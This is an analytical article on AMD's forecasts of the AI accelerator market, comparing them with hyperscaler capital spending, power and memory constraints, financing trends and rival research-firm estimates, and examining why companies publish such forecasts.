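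Some of those other buyers are buying for the same four companies. When a specialist AI cloud buys GPUs and rents them to Microsoft, the purchase appears in the specialist's capital spending and Microsoft records rent. Meta has put its Louisiana data centers in a separate company, of which it owns 20%, and will record its payments for them as operating costs. Epoch AI's totals also leave out ordinary operating leases, so they understate the capacity the four companies control.

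Timing widens the gap further. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to a server maker or a cloud company, but the final buyer may receive or pay for the finished rack a quarter later. With sales growing 90% a year, a three-month delay makes the sellers' revenue look about 17% larger than the buyers' spending, even if every chip ends up in a data center. At the end of 2025, Amazon had more than $10 billion of infrastructure it had not yet paid for.

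### What the buyers had planned when AMD made its forecasts

AMD published its first forecast in 2023, when the buyers' total spending fell slightly, from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion, according to Vanguard's figures. Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut spending that year, Alphabet's spending was roughly flat, and only Microsoft's rose sharply, by 45%. AMD's forecast of 50% annual growth was far above the growth in those budgets, although the companies were already moving money from other projects to AI.

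| AMD's forecast | Buyers' spending or plans at the time | Later spending or plans |
|---|---|---|
| June and December 2023 | Four companies: $154 billion in 2023 | $251 billion in 2024 |
| October 2024 | Four companies: $251 billion in 2024 | $416 billion in 2025 |
| June 2025 | Plans for 2025: Alphabet $75 billion, Meta $65 billion | Alphabet $92 billion, Meta $72 billion |
| November 2025 | Forecast for 2026, including Oracle: over $600 billion | $720–740 billion without Oracle |
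| July 2026 | Four companies' plans for 2026: $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion |

The 2025 plans are from *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, a newsletter article from early that year. Alphabet spent 22% more than planned, and Meta spent 11% more. In December 2025, a month after AMD's $1 trillion forecast, IEEE ComSoc reported a forecast that spending would grow 36% in 2026. The four companies now plan growth of 73% to 78%.

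The increases were not always smooth. Around the time of AMD's October 2024 forecast, Microsoft slowed its data center construction and gave up gigawatts of leases. It also told investors its spending would grow more slowly, then reversed that guidance a quarter later.

Higher prices explain part of the latest increase. In April 2026, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of that to higher prices for memory chips and components. That 13% of the budget buys no additional computing. Meta gave the same reason for raising its planned spending.

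Since July the plans have stopped rising. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reported $745 billion of planned spending at the end of that month, the top of Fitzgerald's range. Meta then raised the low end of its plan by $5 billion, but Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Such delays usually postpone spending. The companies expect to spend more in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks their total will probably reach $1 trillion.

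That would fit AMD's July 2026 forecast fairly well. AMD estimated the 2025 accelerator market at $200 billion, which was 48% of the four companies' capital spending that year. If the ratio stays the same, spending of $1 trillion would imply an accelerator market of $480 billion in 2027, 10% above the $436 billion on AMD's path.

At the same ratio, a $1.5 trillion market in 2030 would imply about $3.1 trillion of spending by the four companies. The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.2 trillion that year, with almost no growth after 2027. The analysts may well be too cautious, as they were about 2026, but spending would have to be more than double their forecast to reach $3.1 trillion.

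### How much power the accelerators would need

The power needed for $1.5 trillion of accelerators depends on how many dollars' worth fit into one gigawatt of data center capacity. Bernstein estimated the total cost of a gigawatt at $35 billion, of which 39%, or $13.7 billion, is GPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which builds servers, estimated $47 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's newest systems, assuming 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each.

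The table assumes that accelerators make up two-thirds of the computing hardware in the Epoch AI and Foxconn estimates, the same share as in Bernstein's estimate. The last row uses Nvidia's figure of $40 billion of potential revenue per gigawatt, minus a fifth for networking.

| Estimate | Accelerators per gigawatt | New power for $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 systems | $13.7 billion | 110 gigawatts |
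| Epoch AI, typical site | $20 billion | 75 gigawatts |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin systems | $22 billion | 69 gigawatts |
| Nvidia, Vera Rubin systems | $32 billion | 47 gigawatts |

AMD and Broadcom estimated addressable sales at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, according to Bernstein. At that rate, $1.5 trillion a year would require 75 to 100 gigawatts a year. Nvidia's figure is probably the most it could earn from a customer who bought everything it sells, since it exceeds Foxconn's entire cost for racks.

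Nvidia's sales in 2026 are enough to equip roughly 14 gigawatts of servers. Yearly additions would have to grow fivefold in four years, or about 50% a year, to reach about 70 gigawatts in 2030. These figures exclude cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's costs imply nearly 1.5 gigawatts of total facility power for each gigawatt of servers.

Electricity is affordable at about $1.3 billion a year for each gigawatt, by Bernstein's estimate, compared with the $35 billion cost of construction. Getting connections, turbines and transformers in time is harder. Bernstein called utility-scale power a key bottleneck, and Meta says it faces growing competition for land, power and skilled workers. Large sites also take years to build, so builders will have to start on many of the sites for 2030's accelerators by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana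 to start operating only in January 2028.

The accelerators in AMD's forecast would need less power if they became more expensive per gigawatt, as they have with each recent Nvidia generation. If a gigawatt held $43 billion of accelerators in 2030, twice Foxconn's figure, $1.5 trillion of accelerators would need only 35 gigawatts. Buyers would accept such prices only if the new chips did enough more work for the same power.

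### Chips, packaging and memory

A rough estimate from Foxconn's figures, at 72 GPUs per rack, is that 69 gigawatts would take nearly 18 million GPUs in a year. Based on Bernstein's rack price, the equipment Nvidia sold in 2025 contained about 3 million. Every accelerator goes through advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its stacks of HBM, so packaging plants would have to handle almost six times as many units as in 2025.

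Memory output would have to rise even more. 18 million GPUs with about 430 gigabytes of HBM each, as much as AMD's newest GPU has, would need 7.6 billion gigabytes. That is more than eight times what Nvidia's 2025 GPUs would have needed if they had all carried 288 gigabytes, as AMD's did that year. Accelerators in 2030 will probably carry more than 430 gigabytes.

These suppliers receive little of the money. Bernstein estimated that chip foundries and memory makers each get 3% to 4% of what a data center costs, while Nvidia's gross profit is about 29%. The recent price rises must have increased the memory makers' share. Yet the suppliers have to build new factories years before the accelerators go on sale. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments give them a reason to build, but those commitments cover only a few years of purchases, and memory was still short in late 2026.

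### Total investment and the revenue to repay it

If accelerators make up 39% of the cost, as Bernstein estimates, spending $1.5 trillion a year on them would require a total investment of $3.8 trillion. The Epoch AI and Foxconn estimates put the share at about 46%, which gives a little over $3.2 trillion. For comparison, US companies' investment in offices, factories, machinery and software was running at $4.3 trillion a year in early 2026, according to Axios.

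Buyers could spend less than this by putting new accelerators into old buildings. But Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so the chips due for replacement in 2030 would be from 2024, when the market was at most about a tenth of AMD's forecast for 2030. Even if buyers replaced all their chips after four years, removing those from 2026 would free only about 14 of the 70 gigawatts.

A larger share of custom chips would raise the investment required. Bernstein estimated that racks of custom chips cut the cost of a data center by about 19%. If the whole saving comes from the accelerators, their share of the total cost falls to about a quarter. If most accelerators were custom chips, the market would therefore need far more data centers to reach the same $1.5 trillion.

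Epoch AI converts construction costs into yearly ones by assuming that every $100 of servers and networking has to bring in $24 a year over its life, including a return for investors, and every $100 of buildings $13. On that assumption, the 2030 investment alone would need to bring in $660 billion to $740 billion a year. The purchases of 2026 to 2029 on AMD's path would still be in use, and including them raises the requirement to between $1.7 trillion and $1.9 trillion a year, before electricity and staff. The requirement would be much higher if chips wore out or became obsolete in three years.

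Current AI revenue is far smaller. *Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Microsoft's at an annual rate of just over $37 billion in the spring of 2026. Total cloud revenue is larger. Tom's Hardware gave first-quarter figures of $37.6 billion for Amazon, $34.7 billion for Microsoft's cloud segment and $20 billion for Google, or about $370 billion a year together. To earn all of the additional $1.7 trillion to $1.9 trillion by early 2031, these businesses would need to grow 41% to 44% a year for five years.

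That is more plausible than it sounds. Google's cloud revenue had grown 63% in a year, and Amazon says its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta and Google can also earn a return through better advertising, without selling any computing. But Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses had grown only about 28% to 30% over the previous year, and 40% growth gets harder to sustain as a business gets larger.

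### Contracts and borrowing

The buyers have already signed contracts for a large part of the next few years' spending. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier.

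Contracts are better evidence than plans, but this $3.2 trillion total is hard to convert into accelerator sales. Some of the leases run for 30 years. According to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), Bloomberg's figures include consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon, and Microsoft's figure dates from June. Even if the whole total were for AI data centers, it would cover at most one year of spending at the 2030 rate.

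Until recently, the companies could pay for nearly everything out of their own earnings. In 2025 the four largest generated about $580 billion in cash from operations, well above their capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2025) puts their free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, at $209 billion for the 12 months to autumn 2025. A year later it was $62 billion, and in the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft's was positive. If spending grows faster than their income, they now have to cover the difference by borrowing or bringing in new investors.

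The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of the system has become more likely to spread. The Bank also credits AI investment with supporting global growth, and expects the companies' financing needs to increase again in 2027. It warns about what happens if investors lower their expectations of AI revenue, but doesn't predict that they will.

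Some lenders have already become more careful. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, October 2026) reported that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit on AI debt. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article, put global AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September. Bond sales vary a lot from month to month, so a single drop of about 80% doesn't establish a trend. The pressure was greatest on Oracle, the investment group SoftBank and the specialist AI clouds. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028, and plans to reduce its early costs through supplier credit and advance payments from customers.

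Parekh expects the industry to build the data centers anyway, but more slowly. If the market fell one year behind AMD's July forecast, sales in 2030 would be about $950 billion instead of $1.4 trillion.

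## Outside estimates of the market and rival forecasts for 2030

AMD's estimate of about $200 billion for the 2025 accelerator market is close to those of independent research firms, but its forecast for 2030 is higher than nearly all of theirs. Most of the firms' newest forecasts come to between $750 billion and $1.25 trillion when converted to accelerators alone. AMD's 2023 and 2024 forecasts were also higher than the firms', but sales so far have been ahead of even AMD's forecasts.

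### How others count the market

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database comes closest to AMD's definition, because it counts chips and leaves out servers, clusters and buildings. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia sold by splitting the company's compute revenue among GPU models and dividing by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell. Its estimates for other suppliers are rougher, especially those for Amazon's Trainium.

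Most research firms count more than accelerators. Omdia includes CPUs with built-in AI circuits, and TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) covers AI CPUs as well as accelerators. Futurum's *The Age of Agentic Silicon* (2026) covers GPUs, custom chips, CPUs and memory for data centers. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) measures whole AI servers and storage systems. Yole Group put data center logic chips, which include GPUs and custom chips, at $198 billion in 2025.

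The table shows their totals in billions of dollars. The 2023 figures for TechInsights and IDC are calculated from each firm's 2024 total and the growth it reported for that year. TechInsights published both numbers in *Datacenter AI Accelerators Q2 2025* (2025).

| Source | What it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Accelerators | 30, then 45 | | 200 | 295 (implied) |
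| Omdia | Accelerators and CPUs with AI circuits | | 123 | 207 (forecast) | |
| TechInsights | Accelerators and AI CPUs | About 55 | 142 | 220 | |
| Futurum | Data center processors and memory | 67 | | 241 | Over 480 (forecast) |
| IDC | AI servers and storage | About 74 | 153 | 318 | 497 (forecast) |

Outside estimates broadly support AMD's figure for 2025. Futurum's 2030 forecasts and growth rates imply that GPUs brought in about $158 billion in 2025 and custom chips $37 billion, a total of $195 billion. The Omdia, TechInsights and Yole figures are all within 10% of AMD's, though the highest of them includes CPUs. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nvidia makes up most of the market and every firm can read its financial reports.

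AMD's first estimate of the 2023 market, $30 billion, was too low, as Nvidia's accounts show. AMD's later estimate of $45 billion is much more accurate. Subtracting it from Futurum's 2023 total would leave about $22 billion for CPUs and separate memory, which is plausible, since Futurum put CPUs alone at $29 billion in 2025.

TechInsights' figures suggest a larger 2023 market, but they are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2025) put the GPU accelerator market at $129 billion in 2024, 2.5 times the 2023 figure. That implies about $52 billion in 2023, more than Nvidia's entire data center revenue that year, which was $43 billion including networking. TechInsights may have used the prices that final buyers paid, including server makers' markup.

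### Why totals for the same year differ

A server costs more than the accelerators in it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs sold for about 38% more than the GPUs alone. IDC's 2025 total is 59% above AMD's, partly because IDC also counts storage and some AI servers that have no accelerator.

In 2026, memory prices became an even larger source of disagreement. In April, IDC's *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (2026) forecast $477 billion of data center chip sales for the year. Gartner (2026) expected AI data centers to account for $568 billion, or 36.5% of all chip revenue, and Yole Group forecast about $732 billion for all data centers.

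Most of the difference between the IDC and Gartner forecasts is in memory, so it does not necessarily reflect different views of AI demand. IDC forecast $595 billion of memory sales across the whole chip industry in 2026, and Gartner, four months later, forecast $837 billion. For all other chips, their forecasts were $694 billion and $718 billion, less than 4% apart. AMD's accelerator market includes only the memory packaged with the processor, which leaves out much of the rise in memory prices.

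IDC reports that sales of GPU servers grew 28% from a year earlier, to $87.4 billion, in the second quarter of 2026 (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*). Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in roughly the same quarter. IDC's latest figure is reasonable, at about 30% above Nvidia's compute revenue for the period. But its figure for a year earlier, about $68 billion, was twice Nvidia's compute revenue at the time, and a server markup of 100% is not believable. IDC probably overestimated 2025 sales, which would make its growth rates since then too low.

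### AMD's early forecasts beside the others

In August 2023, two months after AMD first forecast a $150 billion market for 2027, Gartner (2023) put the 2023 market for AI chips at $53.4 billion. It expected $119.4 billion in 2027, according to ITPro's *AI chips revenue to reach $53 billion in 2023, Gartner predicts*. AMD's 2027 forecast was 26% higher, even though Gartner also counted chips outside data centers, in phones, PCs and other devices.

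The gap widened when AMD raised its forecast to $400 billion in December 2023. DigiWorld's *AI buildouts will drive GPU and other accelerator revenues* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro Group forecast $390 billion in 2028 for all the main components of servers and storage systems. Dell'Oro expected accelerator revenue to grow 38% a year, while AMD expected about 70%.

Gartner (2024) was much further off. In May 2024 it forecast that accelerators in servers would bring in $21 billion that year and $33 billion in 2028. Five months later, AMD forecast $500 billion for 2028, 15 times as much. Gartner's 2024 total for AI chips of every kind, $71 billion, was also well below the $96 billion that Nvidia alone earned from data center compute that year, so a narrow definition of accelerators does not explain the error.

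Omdia's estimate of the 2024 market was close to AMD's. Lightwave's *AI data center chip to grow to $151B market in 2029* (2024) reported in August 2024 that Omdia expected a market of $78 billion that year, and AMD's October forecast implied $73 billion to $76 billion. But Omdia expected growth to slow sharply after 2026, and its 2029 forecast works out at 14% growth a year, compared with 62% in AMD's forecast. A year later, Omdia had raised its estimate for 2024 to $123 billion.

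The table compares these forecasts, and three from 2025, with Nvidia's and AMD's accelerator sales. Those sales exclude custom chips, so the whole market probably passed some of the forecasts earlier than the table shows. The February 2025 forecast comes from Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2025).

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | When Nvidia's and AMD's sales passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AMD | $150 billion in 2027 | 2025 |
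| August 2023 | Gartner, all AI chips | $119 billion in 2027 | 2025 |
| December 2023 | AMD | $400 billion in 2027 | Not yet |
| May 2024 | Gartner, server accelerators | $33 billion in 2028 | 2023 |
| August 2024 | Omdia | $151 billion in 2029 | 2025 |
| October 2024 | AMD | $500 billion in 2028 | Not yet |
| February 2025 | Dell'Oro | $382 billion in 2029 | Not yet ($310 billion expected in 2026) |
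| May 2025 | TechInsights, including AI CPUs | $457 billion in 2030 | Not yet |
| August 2025 | Omdia | $286 billion in 2030 | 2026 (estimate) |

AMD's forecasts were high for their time in both 2023 and 2024, and its December 2023 forecast was the closest of those made in these two years. That doesn't prove AMD had better reasons, because in a boom the highest forecast looks best however the forecaster arrived at it.

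### Forecasts for 2030 on a common scale

Nvidia's August 2025 forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion covers all AI infrastructure. If accelerators make up 39% to 46% of the cost of an AI data center, as estimates from Bernstein, Epoch AI and Foxconn suggest, that forecast implies accelerator sales of $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by the end of the decade. AMD's forecast of $1.4 trillion is within that range, but both companies sell accelerators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than an independent forecast would be.

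Among the research firms, Dell'Oro Group has the forecast closest to AMD's. Its *Data Center IT Semiconductors & Components 5-Year Forecasts* (2026) puts the market for data center chips and components at $1.8 trillion in 2030, with accelerators as the largest part. AMD's figure would be 78% of that total. Accelerators are 69% of the market in Futurum's 2030 forecast, and the same share of Dell'Oro's total would be $1.25 trillion. The accelerator portion of Dell'Oro's total is probably lower, because that total also includes hard drives, solid-state drives and network cards.

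Futurum expects a data center chip market of $1.21 trillion in 2030, including $604.5 billion of GPUs and $237.2 billion of custom chips. Together, these two categories make an accelerator market of $842 billion, 40% less than AMD's forecast. Futurum also lists $197.6 billion of HBM, but this should not be added to the accelerator total, because GPUs, custom chips, CPUs and separate memory already make up the whole $1.21 trillion. Futurum's GPU figure for 2025 is also close to Nvidia's and AMD's combined sales, which include HBM. Adding the HBM would raise the accelerator total to only $1.04 trillion.

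IDC forecasts $1.21 trillion in spending on AI servers and storage in 2030. If both IDC and AMD were right, accelerators would cost more than the servers containing them. AMD's estimate of the 2025 accelerator market was 63% of IDC's total for that year. At the same ratio, IDC's 2030 forecast implies about $760 billion of accelerators. Using the H100 server markup instead gives about $880 billion.

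Yole Group gives two totals, $1.39 trillion and $1.53 trillion, for all data center chips in 2031, a year after AMD's target date. It expects memory to exceed half a trillion dollars, which leaves $0.9 trillion to $1 trillion for accelerators and all other chips, although Yole may count some HBM as memory rather than as part of accelerators.

| Forecaster and date | What it covers | Forecast for 2030 | Approximate accelerator sales |
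|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, July 2026 | Accelerators | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Nvidia, August 2025 | All AI infrastructure | $3 trillion to $4 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| Dell'Oro Group, August 2026 | Data center chips and components | $1.8 trillion | Up to $1.25 trillion |
| Futurum, July 2026 | Data center processors and memory | $1.21 trillion | $842 billion |
| IDC, July 2026 | AI servers and storage | $1.21 trillion | $760 billion to $880 billion |
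| TechInsights, January 2026 | Accelerators and AI CPUs | Over $800 billion | About $800 billion |

Two other forecasts don't fit the table. In April 2026, IDC expected all data center chips to bring in only $843 billion in 2030, but that forecast already looks out of date. It included $281 billion for processors, accelerators and networking chips in 2026, less than Nvidia will probably earn from compute alone. (IDC may have counted HBM separately, as memory.)

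Gartner expects AI data centers to account for more than 53% of chip revenue in 2030 but gives no total for that year. If the share were 53% and accelerators were the only chips in AI data centers, AMD's forecast of a $1.4 trillion accelerator market would require a total chip market of $2.6 trillion. Chip revenue would have to grow 11% a year to reach that level from the $1.94 trillion Gartner forecasts for 2027. But AI data centers also use other chips. If accelerators made up 69% of their chip revenue, as in Futurum's forecast for data centers generally, the total chip market would have to reach about $3.8 trillion.

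### The case for a lower figure

TBR called AMD's $1.4 trillion forecast a best-case scenario but did not publish a lower figure or explain its objection. Its specific doubts are about AMD's own position, such as whether customers will treat AMD as more than a second source after Nvidia. Futurum's optimistic case for all data center chips in 2030 is $2.2 trillion, and its pessimistic case is $747 billion. If accelerators keep the same 69% share in both cases, they would account for about $1.5 trillion and $520 billion, so AMD's forecast is close to Futurum's optimistic case.

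The forecasts differ most on growth after 2027. Futurum expects the data center chip market to more than double in 2026 and grow another 54% in 2027, both faster than the 48% a year that AMD's forecast implies for accelerators. Futurum's final figure of $1.21 trillion implies growth of no more than 18% a year after that. IDC expects AI infrastructure spending to rise only 12% in 2030.

Nvidia's outlook implies about $535 billion of Nvidia compute revenue in 2027. Growth of 18% a year from that amount would lead to about $880 billion in 2030, while reaching $1.4 trillion would take 38% a year. Including custom chips would make the 2027 market larger and the required growth somewhat lower. Su and the research firms all expect growth to slow, but they disagree about how much.

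Cheaper computing is one reason to expect a sharp slowdown. Omdia argued in 2025 that developers were moving to smaller, specialized models and that each generation of models needed less computing for the same work, thanks to better training data, model designs and ways of running them. Sales have already shown Omdia's number to be badly wrong, but its argument could still prove right later. Both this argument and Su's, which is based on token growth, depend on whether use grows faster than costs fall.

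Custom chips could lower spending without reducing the amount of computing. Futurum says they are about 75% cheaper than equivalent GPU deployments, and its research director Brendan Burke expects them eventually to take over every inference job they can run. At that saving, the $237 billion of custom chips in Futurum's forecast would do the work of about $950 billion of GPUs. Adding the $605 billion of GPUs it also forecasts gives the equivalent of $1.55 trillion of GPUs, more than AMD forecasts. Futurum and AMD could therefore be expecting similar amounts of computing and disagreeing mainly about its price.

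The 75% may be too generous, since Bernstein's estimates imply a saving of about half on the accelerators. Futurum's forecast would then be equivalent to about $1.08 trillion of GPUs. Either way, the result depends heavily on the share of custom chips. Su expects GPUs to be the vast majority of the market, while Futurum gives them 72% of accelerator revenue in 2030. Dell'Oro expected custom chips to make up half of all accelerators shipped by 2029 but GPUs to still bring in more revenue, Converge Digest reported.

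High prices are another reason for caution. According to Stolarski and colleagues, the average GPU server cost about $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, while shipments fell 11%. Suppliers mainly blamed memory prices and shortages. Buyers were also ordering further ahead to protect themselves, so some 2026 sales could be early purchases for 2027 or later. Dell'Oro Group expects component prices to moderate by 2030, and Burke expects memory costs to reset in 2028.

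The server count makes volume look weaker than it is, because a new server can do far more work than an old one. Nvidia's equipment sales, measured by the power the equipment uses, will probably grow by 73% to 87% in 2026. But falling memory prices would still reduce the dollar value of each accelerator.

The research firms also point to physical and financial limits. IDC names power supply as the main obstacle to opening new data centers, followed by memory shortages, export controls and conflict in the Middle East. In Futurum's pessimistic case, investors question the returns on AI, and advanced packaging and electricity grids cannot keep up. Prickett Morgan says companies might build the capacity and not find customers for it.

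### AMD's answer

AMD mainly responds that it knows what the largest buyers are planning. Futurum Group reported in its review of the July event that customers had committed to as much as 14 gigawatts of AMD equipment: up to 6 each for OpenAI and Meta and up to 2 for Anthropic. Su told analysts that demand for the MI450 chips and Helios had exceeded AMD's original expectations and that the company was increasing production.

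Burke, who wrote the review, thought AMD's work with OpenAI and Anthropic set its market forecast apart from "typical keynote inflation". His firm, Futurum, had published a forecast for accelerators about three weeks earlier that was 40% lower than AMD's, and the review does not compare the two. Futurum also discloses that it does or has done paid work for companies named in the review.

The commitments are good evidence for AMD's sales over the next few years but weak evidence for the size of the market in 2030. AMD has estimated $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, so all 14 gigawatts would be worth $210 billion to $280 billion, spread over several years. That total is at most a fifth of what AMD expects all suppliers to sell in 2030 alone.

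The research firms' own revisions support AMD better. In October 2025, IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) forecast $758 billion in spending for 2029. IDC raised that forecast to more than $902 billion in February 2026 (Fernandez, *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, 2026) and to $1.08 trillion in July, a 42% increase in nine months. IDC had earlier expected a slowdown in late 2025 and early 2026 but dropped that forecast because suppliers and buyers had so many orders and projects lined up, according to ICT Business' *AI Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758 Billion by 2029*.

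Between January and August 2026, Dell'Oro Group nearly doubled its 2030 forecast for data center capital spending to more than $3 trillion, according to its *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*. TechInsights raised its 2030 forecast for accelerators and AI CPUs from $457 billion in May 2025 to over $700 billion in November and over $800 billion in January 2026. To match AMD's figure, TechInsights would have to raise its forecast by another 75%, about the same percentage increase as in those eight months.

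## Why companies publish such forecasts and how far they can be trusted

AMD defends its forecasts by saying that it talks to the companies that will buy the chips and that the doubters have been wrong so far. Su told investors in November 2025 that "it is always hard to call what a TAM is," but she judged the earlier figures "closer to right than wrong" and credited AMD's discussions with customers, The Next Platform reported.

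She recalled that the series began at $300 billion, but it began at $150 billion. This was probably a slip of memory, because the lower figure would have helped her answer people who called the forecasts too high. However, the lower figure weakens the claim that the forecasts were close to right. Nvidia's and AMD's accelerator sales in 2025 were 143% above the path of the $150 billion forecast, by far the largest error of any AMD forecast for that year.

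Su was more modest in July 2026, when a reporter asked why she expected such growth even though businesses were starting to watch their spending on tokens. She answered that forecasting a market is very hard "because you're probably not going to be right". According to GamesBeat's *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*, she then said that customers would economize but that AI adoption was "up and to the right" no matter what. This is a claim only about direction, and it could be true even if the market turned out much smaller than AMD forecast. For example, an accelerator market growing 15% a year would reach only about $400 billion in 2030.

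Su's better argument was that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have to plan several years ahead with AMD so that the chips, power and buildings are ready together. AMD is also acting on those plans. According to 金融界, Su said in October that AMD needed more advanced manufacturing capacity and was planning its supply for the next three to five years. A company that reserves factory capacity loses money if demand doesn't come, so AMD presumably believes what it tells investors about its own sales. But AMD expects to supply only a small part of the market, so it could sell everything it plans to make even if the whole market fell far short of $1.4 trillion.

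### What AMD gains from a large forecast

AMD has given most of its accelerator forecasts at its own product launches, where they help to sell the products. When AMD launched its Helios rack in July 2026, Su predicted that GPUs would dominate AI chips and that demand for CPUs would also rise (Fortune, 2026). Helios contains both kinds of chip. She gave the newest forecast in October while presenting Helios and Helion, a rack for AI agent workloads that 财联社 described as holding more than 32,000 CPU cores.

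A large market also makes a small share valuable. A tenth of a $1 trillion market is $100 billion a year, nearly three times AMD's revenue in 2025. AMD (2025) put "the $1 Trillion Compute Market" in the headline of its press release for the November investor event, directly above its targets of more than 35% annual revenue growth and earnings of more than $20 a share. An investor who accepts the market forecast need only assume that AMD will win a modest share to find those targets reasonable.

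AMD states most of these numbers as minimums, so they are less likely to prove wrong. At the same event, it forecast that total revenue would grow by more than 35% a year, with data center revenue growing by more than 60% and its other businesses by about 10%. The Next Platform objected that those two rates would make total revenue grow much faster than 35%. Starting from about $16 billion of data center revenue out of $34 billion, five years at those rates would give total growth of about 42% a year. "More than 35%" is consistent with that, but it is a poor guide to what AMD actually expects.

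Rival forecasts also add some pressure. According to AMD's transcript of the Bank of America conference in June 2026, Jean Hu's interviewer described chip companies topping each other's estimates of the CPU market: one had raised its figure to $100 billion, AMD had gone to $120 billion, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had suggested it could be up to $200 billion. The interviewer asked which number was right, a question he said investors asked all the time. Seven weeks later AMD raised its own figure to about $220 billion. AMD may simply have learned more about demand for agents, but a company with the lowest forecast in its industry risks looking as if it has missed something.

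Companies face little penalty for getting a market forecast wrong. Investors find out within months if AMD misses its revenue forecast for the next quarter, but they can't check a market forecast for 2030 until early 2031. AMD has so far replaced or extended every market forecast long before its target year.

### The legal shield

US law also makes forecasts safer to publish. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from many investor lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", which include projections of revenue and future economic performance. A listed company can use this protection, known as a safe harbor, in either of two ways:

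- It can identify the statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about the important factors that could make it wrong.
- If it gave no adequate warning, it still escapes liability unless the investors prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

A speaker giving a forecast aloud can warn that results may differ and refer listeners to a document that lists the factors. AMD does this at the start of its earnings calls. On the call for the fourth quarter of 2025, it referred listeners to the "cautionary statement" in its press release for what could cause actual "results to differ materially", according to a slightly garbled transcript, AllMind AI's *AMD Q4 2025 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*.

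The safe harbor doesn't stop the government's securities regulator from bringing a case. It also doesn't cover plain statements about the present or past, so AMD's estimate of the 2025 market probably has less protection than its forecast for 2030. But in practice, an investor who relied on the $1.4 trillion figure would have very little chance of recovering a loss if the market turned out to be half that size.

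The legal warning attached to AMD's market forecast doesn't make the forecast wrong. AMD attaches the same kind of warning to its revenue outlook for the next quarter, which is usually fairly accurate, so the warning doesn't show how confident AMD is in a particular number. But with the warning in place, the threat of lawsuits gives AMD little reason to choose a lower number.

### Customers' plans can overlap

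Customers' plans are good evidence only if AMD counts each project once. Su told reporters in July that Anthropic would use AMD's chips through large clouds, smaller AI clouds and perhaps its own data centers. An AI developer that wants one gigawatt of computing might ask two cloud companies to bid for the work, and all three might ask AMD about chips. AMD would then hear about three gigawatts of demand, worth $45 billion to $60 billion at its own estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, although only one gigawatt would be built.

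Several suppliers may also hear about the same project. Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025), in *Dizzying deal delirium*, noted that OpenAI was taking a 10% stake in AMD while Nvidia was investing $100 billion in OpenAI. The AMD stake consists of warrants that let OpenAI buy up to 10% of the company. If OpenAI discusses one site with both suppliers, AMD can correctly count it once in the total market, whoever wins the order. But AMD would count the site twice if it added its own customers' plans to an estimate of Nvidia's orders. Its slides don't show which method it uses.

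In the near term, AMD can catch many cases where two customers' plans count the same demand. CEO Lisa Su said AMD had planned the exact data centers that would receive the first Helios racks. Knowing the sites lets AMD notice when two customers are planning for the same building. It can't yet do this for much of the capacity due in 2030, because no one has chosen the sites.

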